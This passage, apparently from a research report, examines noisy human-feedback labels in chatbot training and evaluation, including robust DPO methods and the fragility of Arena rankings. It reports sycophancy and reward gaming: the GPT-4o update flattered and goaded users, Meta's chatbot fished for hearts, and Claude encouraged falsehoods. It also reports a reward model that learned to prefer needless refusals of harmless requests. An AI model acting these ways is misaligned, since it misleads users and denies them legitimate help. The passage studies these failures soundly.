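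A language model then sorted the users' reactions into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral cases, which left about 186,000 answers with a score from 1 to 4. Dropping them assumes that silence and neutral replies contain no usable information, and it gives no weight to people who rarely express an opinion.

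The researchers added about 12,310 positive examples by also counting neutral messages as positive if they were close to a message with praise and on a similar subject. They checked this assumption on only 20 cases, 18 of which supported it. If a user praised one answer and silently put up with the next, the second would be wrongly counted as positive.

Some labels may not come from users. Under its instructions, the sorting model could judge an answer itself if the user's message was unclear, and mark the answer as positive or negative. In those cases, the reward model learns from another model's opinion that has been labeled as user feedback.

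Complaints about refusals received special treatment. If someone asks for help with a crime and the chatbot declines, an angry reply would normally count against the refusal. Peng and colleagues had a model check whether the request was harmful and the refusal therefore justified, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. To measure the effect, they trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without this step:

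| Test | With corrected labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request: prefers the refusal | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless request: prefers the helpful answer | 72.0% | 97.0% |

So few labels probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare in WildChat, and most of what the reward model could learn about them came from complaints. Peng and colleagues emphasize that the correction improved results on harmful requests, but it also raised the share of the harmless cases in which the reward model preferred a needless refusal from 3% to 28%.

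The correction also depends on the checking model correctly identifying harmful requests. A nurse who asks about lethal doses so she can avoid them may have good reason to complain about a refusal. If the checking model classifies her question as dangerous, it will override her complaint.

Han and colleagues had the same problem with heart reactions on Meta's chatbot, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal. They tried removing such examples with a safety filter, but this helped only slightly. They kept the data and relied on a separate reward model for safety to counteract the bias.

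### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

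The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the company's account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

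A small change in weight can have this effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. Honest criticism scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted user ratings, while flattery scores 7 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, criticism scores higher, 7.7 to 7.2. If they make up 30%, flattery scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1, and training makes flattery more likely.

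OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update, and none was designed specifically to detect flattery. The company tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it had learned to earn good ratings. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

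The problem came from treating users' immediate approval as a measure of whether an answer was good for them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that trolls or careless users caused it. A person who gives a thumbs up to a flattering answer may be truthfully reporting that they enjoyed it. A filter for dishonest users would keep that rating, and more ratings like it would reinforce the error.

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta provides clearer evidence of how ratings affect a model, because they trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts and assigned users to them at random. A moderate weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a high weight by 28%, from about 1 in 1,000 messages to roughly 1.3. The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, which affected all users even though few messages received hearts. The scores for helpfulness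 and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. When they pushed the method too far, the model began to add farewells likely to attract hearts, such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Anthropic's data suggests that approval can be misleading in more serious conversations too. Sharma and colleagues used a model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. The conversations it flagged as moderate or severe risks received more thumbs up than average. These risks were not proven harms, and some users may simply have wanted firm advice. But some users immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and a rating given before they sent it could not have reflected that regret.

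After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is harder to measure than a click, and Han and colleagues note that it is difficult to predict from individual answers whether users will keep coming back. Asking users later would also miss some errors. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had encouraged, and had often acted on them. Most of these users still believed the falsehoods and expressed no regret.

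## What the remaining noise does to trained models and rankings

No filter catches every bad label, so developers train and rank models on data that still contains errors. The harm depends on how many errors remain, and even more on whether they are biased in one direction.

### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose that people prefer model A's answer to model B's in a share *P* of comparisons, and that annotators reverse a share *e* of the labels at random. A gets credit for a win if people prefer it and the label is correct, or if they prefer B and the label is wrong. A's recorded win rate is therefore

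P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula. If the error rate *e* is 20%, a true win rate of 75% appears as 65%. A lead of 400 points on the Elo scale means odds of 10 to 1, so A's lead shrinks from 191 points to 108. The 20% error rate could mean that saboteurs supplied a fifth of the labels and reversed them all, or that 40% of the labels were guesses, since half of all guesses are right.

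Random errors pull every win rate towards 50%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, the better model still wins most of the recorded comparisons, but it takes more votes to be sure which model is better. At an error rate of 20%, each win rate is only 0.6 times as far from 50% as it should be. Two closely matched models then need about 2.8 times as many votes (1/0.6²) for the same precision, and a pair with a true win rate of 75% needs about 3.4 times as many.

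Random errors also fit badly with the Bradley–Terry model, which multiplies odds. If model A beats model B 75% of the time and B beats model C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the first two win rates are recorded as 65%. Bradley–Terry then predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, but the recorded rate would be 74%. No set of scores fits all three rates, so a model's score starts to depend on which opponents it was compared with.

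A reward model trained on such labels learns smaller differences between responses. If 75% of people prefer one response, it should score 1.10 points higher than the other, but it scores only 0.62 higher when 20% of the labels are wrong. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, so smaller differences in reward change its behaviour less. They can compensate by giving the reward more weight, but only if errors are equally common across the data. If annotators get 5% of coding comparisons wrong and 30% of medical ones, the chatbot will learn more from its coding data than from its medical data.

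### Why more data does not cure systematic errors

Collecting more labels can make a developer more certain of a wrong conclusion. Suppose that attentive annotators prefer the longer of two answers 45% of the time, but 20% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer one. The longer answer is then chosen 56% of the time (0.8 × 45% + 20%). With 1,000 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 59%. With 100,000, it narrows to between 55.7% and 56.3%, but it is still centered on 56% rather than 45%.

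Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's early preference data after reversing some of the labels. They chose these labels at random in one version and by length in the other, so that the second version favoured shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model picked the response that people had preferred in a separate test set, where guessing would score 50%. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. GAPO, their own method, gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome changes easily when they disturb the model slightly.

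| Training method and type of error | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary DPO, by length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO, random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
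| GAPO, by length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

With ordinary DPO, reversing 10% of the labels based on length did more damage than reversing 40% at random. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since accuracy sometimes rose as the errors increased. But Dr. DPO, which worked well with random errors, did worse than guessing once 20% of the labels were systematically wrong.

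Real annotators' errors can also skew in one direction, as when inconsistent annotators gave low harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, ideology and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

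### A loss function that allows for wrong labels

A developer who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage. If *e* is 20% and the recorded win rate is 65%, the true rate is (65% − 20%) / 0.6, or 75%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the equivalent correction for training, known as robust DPO. It replaces the loss *L* for each comparison with

[(1 − e) × L(label) − e × L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e)

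With an error rate *e* of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33. Suppose one response is truly better, so 80% of annotators give the correct label and 20% give the wrong one. The average weight is then 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on the correct label and 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0 on the wrong one. On average, the negative weight cancels the effect of the wrong labels, and the loss is the same as it would be with perfect labels.

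If a model already scores the better response one point higher, its ordinary loss is 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. When 20% of labels are wrong, these average 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label. But the corrected losses are further apart than the ordinary ones, so their average is less precise. If *e* is 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

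The corrected loss is right on average, but that helps less when each comparison has only one label. The loss keeps falling without limit as a model grows more confident in a recorded label, so a model large enough to memorize the data can reduce it by becoming ever more certain of every label, including the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues propose a different loss that limits how much a comparison can add to the total when the model strongly disagrees with its label. They prove that their method tolerates an estimate of *e* that is too high, but they assume that everyone would prefer the same response if there were no noise.

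Developers rarely know *e*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation, while Wang and colleagues cite 20% to 40%. If the true rate is 20%, a developer who assumes 10% corrects the recorded 65% to only 69%, and one who assumes 30% overcorrects it to 88%.

Even a correct average error rate can mislead if annotators differ. Suppose that the people who label coding answers make no errors, those who label medical answers get 40% wrong, and the developer assumes 20% for everyone. If the true win rate is 75% in both fields, the coding labels show 75%, which the correction raises to 92%. The medical labels show 55%, which it raises to only 58%. The correction makes the coding estimate worse and leaves most of the medical error in place. Estimating each annotator's reliability separately would help, but it requires several labels for each item.

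In simulations with known preferences, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, separated a model's errors about which features people value from errors only about how strongly they value them. When the mistakes in the data were random, a loss corrected for noise cut the total error from 0.63 to 0.41 but left the error about which features matter at 0.38. When the mistakes depended on an irrelevant feature, the error about which features matter was 0.59, and the correction again did not reduce it. On clean data, assuming noise raised the total error to 0.45, compared with 0.16 for ordinary training.

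### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Luo and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 19,852 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. They gave 2,000 prompts to this model and to a version trained on the original labels by ordinary DPO, then used a reward model to judge the answers. A score of 50% means the two were judged equally good. Each figure averages three training runs.

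| Training method | No added errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, with the true error rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss undid only part of the damage, although the researchers gave it the true error rate. The last two methods assess each comparison by how strongly its label conflicts with the model's predictions. PLC-DPO estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie. RW-DPO, designed by Luo and colleagues, gives most labels full weight and reduces the weight of those that conflict with the predictions.

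Both methods beat ordinary training on the original labels, even when 30% of the labels were wrong, but not mainly by finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO was as likely to apply a correction to a right label as to a wrong one. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the wrong labels and 11% to 13% of the right ones. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when there were no added errors, so part of their advantage must come from something else.

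It is often impossible to tell from a single label whether it is a mistake. If 75% of people prefer one response, a vote for the other could be a slip or an honest minority view. Luo and colleagues prove that, if reversed and correct labels are equally likely, even someone who knows the true preferences will misclassify at least 25% of the labels on such a comparison. Clear-cut comparisons are easier, since honest people seldom choose the worse response.

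Random label errors also harm larger models. Cho and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and measured how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for length. Reversing 20% of the labels reduced this win rate from 32.1% to 25.1%. GAPO still did better, but its win rate also fell, from 35.7% to 27.8%. Of the fifth of comparisons to which GAPO gave the least weight, only 30% had reversed labels, so GAPO also reduced the influence of many good labels.

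*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of an error depend on the comparison. DPO and SimPO lost the most accuracy, while methods designed for noise, including the corrected loss, were moderately robust. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reversed up to 40% of safety labels and found that existing robust methods also deteriorated under severe noise. Its most successful method used a separate reward model that the wrong labels had not affected, but a developer needs a reliable source of judgments to build such a model.

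### Filtering compared with training on everything

Removing suspicious comparisons reduces the error rate but also the amount of data. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and 20% of the labels are wrong. A filter as accurate as RW-DPO's flags would remove 30% of the wrong labels and 12% of the correct ones, leaving 8,440 comparisons with an error rate of 16.6%. For closely matched responses, the value of the data is proportional to the number of comparisons times (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so this filter would increase the value by only about 5%. A filter that removed 80% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones would increase it by 80%.

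*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
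| Remove comparisons that most of six reward models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only comparisons that all six contradict | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove comparisons that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing comparisons by majority vote worked better than training on the full data for all four datasets. Reversing the labels usually did worse than removing the comparisons. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the flagged comparisons in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Reversing the label doesn't help when neither response is good.

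Some filters lowered the score compared with no filtering, and one for overly easy or uninformative instructions did so on all four datasets. The unanimous rule removes only a subset of what the majority rule removes, yet on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the score while the majority rule raised it by a third. The number of wrong labels removed therefore can't fully explain the results, and small changes to a filter can have large effects.

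Without any cleaning, the corrected loss scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets in the same tests, for instance 4.24 compared with 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. Removing comparisons by majority vote improved its scores on all four.

These results are somewhat circular, because reward models chose the data and another reward model graded the outcome. Human preferences that existing reward models fail to predict may be mistakes, but they may also be what a developer most needs to learn. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they could not count how many good comparisons each filter removed, because they had no known correct labels.

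### Noise in vote-based rankings

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, December 2024) examined how careless votes might affect Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It treated a public set of about 55,000 votes on 64 models as correct, then replaced some of them with random votes. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b, the only other model followed, stayed 21st.

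Random votes should make all models look more alike without favouring any of them. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which looks like chance among models with similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so relatively few votes determined their positions. The experiment shows that exact ranks in the middle of such a table mean little. Zhao and colleagues say they could not estimate how many real votes are careless.

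Zhao and colleagues also asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions. Agreement never exceeded 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was sometimes worse than chance. The researchers therefore suggest finding careless voters by comparing voters' overall rankings of the models, since people tend to agree more on those than on individual answers.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. On Chatbot Arena, two were enough:

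| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (AI with web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes recorded losses by one version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results move Bradley–Terry scores the most. If a model is expected to beat an opponent 95% of the time, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win. Removing the two losses moved this version into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4.

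Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, so deleting two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Their result shows how close the top two models were rather than how much noise the votes contained. They attribute the stability of MT-Bench partly to its expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. But MT-Bench also compared only six models, and first place is easier to settle when the leader is well ahead. Two models with almost equal leaderboard scores are best treated as tied. Huang and colleagues also found that in some rankings based on confidence intervals, a sole leader lost that status after a few votes were deleted.

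In 2024 the site already used software to detect bots, limited daily votes from each network address and looked for voters whose choices differed from the usual pattern. It also discarded votes if an answer revealed the model's name. Zhao and colleagues note that these measures catch bots better than they catch careless people. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) concludes that, without such defences, someone promoting a model could change its rank with roughly a thousand votes. The site worked with the researchers to strengthen its defences, including by adding logins, and said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the rankings. The site's ranking code is public, so when the votes are public too, outsiders can test how sensitive a ranking is to changes in them.

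Even honest votes can produce a misleading score if a developer chooses which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and that the site did not require developers to publish every result. If 27 versions were equally good and random variation typically shifted each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high, compared with about 8 points for three versions. Scoring the chosen version only on votes collected after the choice would remove this error.

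*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing all scores and limiting private tests, for example to three versions at a time. It also asks the site to show models more evenly. The site had promised consistent sampling in December 2024, but the researchers saw large differences afterwards. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Wrong answers in test sets

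Wrong labels also affect the tests developers use to measure progress. Researchers who test a reward model on Anthropic's preference data treat the human choices as the correct answers, but Yeh and Li cite evidence that 20% to 30% of that data is unreliable. If that share of the answers is wrong, a perfect model would score only 70% to 80%. GAPO's best score of 66.8% would then correspond to a true accuracy of between 78% and 92%, if the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. Some of the supposed errors may be honest differences of opinion, in which case there is no single true accuracy.

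Yeh and Li also report that Lambert and colleagues found unreliable labels when they assembled a benchmark for reward models from existing datasets. Lambert's team checked the examples by hand and removed those with incorrect labels. Checking by hand works well when a careful reader can see which answer is better. It is harder for an exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions come from specialists in many fields, because only another specialist can tell whether the official answer is wrong.

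Wrong official answers matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10% of an exam's official answers are wrong and that a model never gives those wrong answers. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly scores 36%, and only about one in 16 of its answers marked wrong is correct. A model that answers 90% correctly scores 81%, and almost half of its answers marked wrong are correct. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%.

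A score above 90% on this exam would be a warning sign, because a model could reach it only by matching some of the exam's wrong answers. The model might have seen the official answers in training, or learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question. In that case, correcting the exam would lower the model's score.

An audit can introduce its own bias if specialists recheck only the questions on which leading models were marked wrong. They will find correct answers that were marked wrong but miss wrong answers that were marked correct, so their corrections can only raise those models' scores. Rechecking a random sample as well would show how common both kinds of error are.
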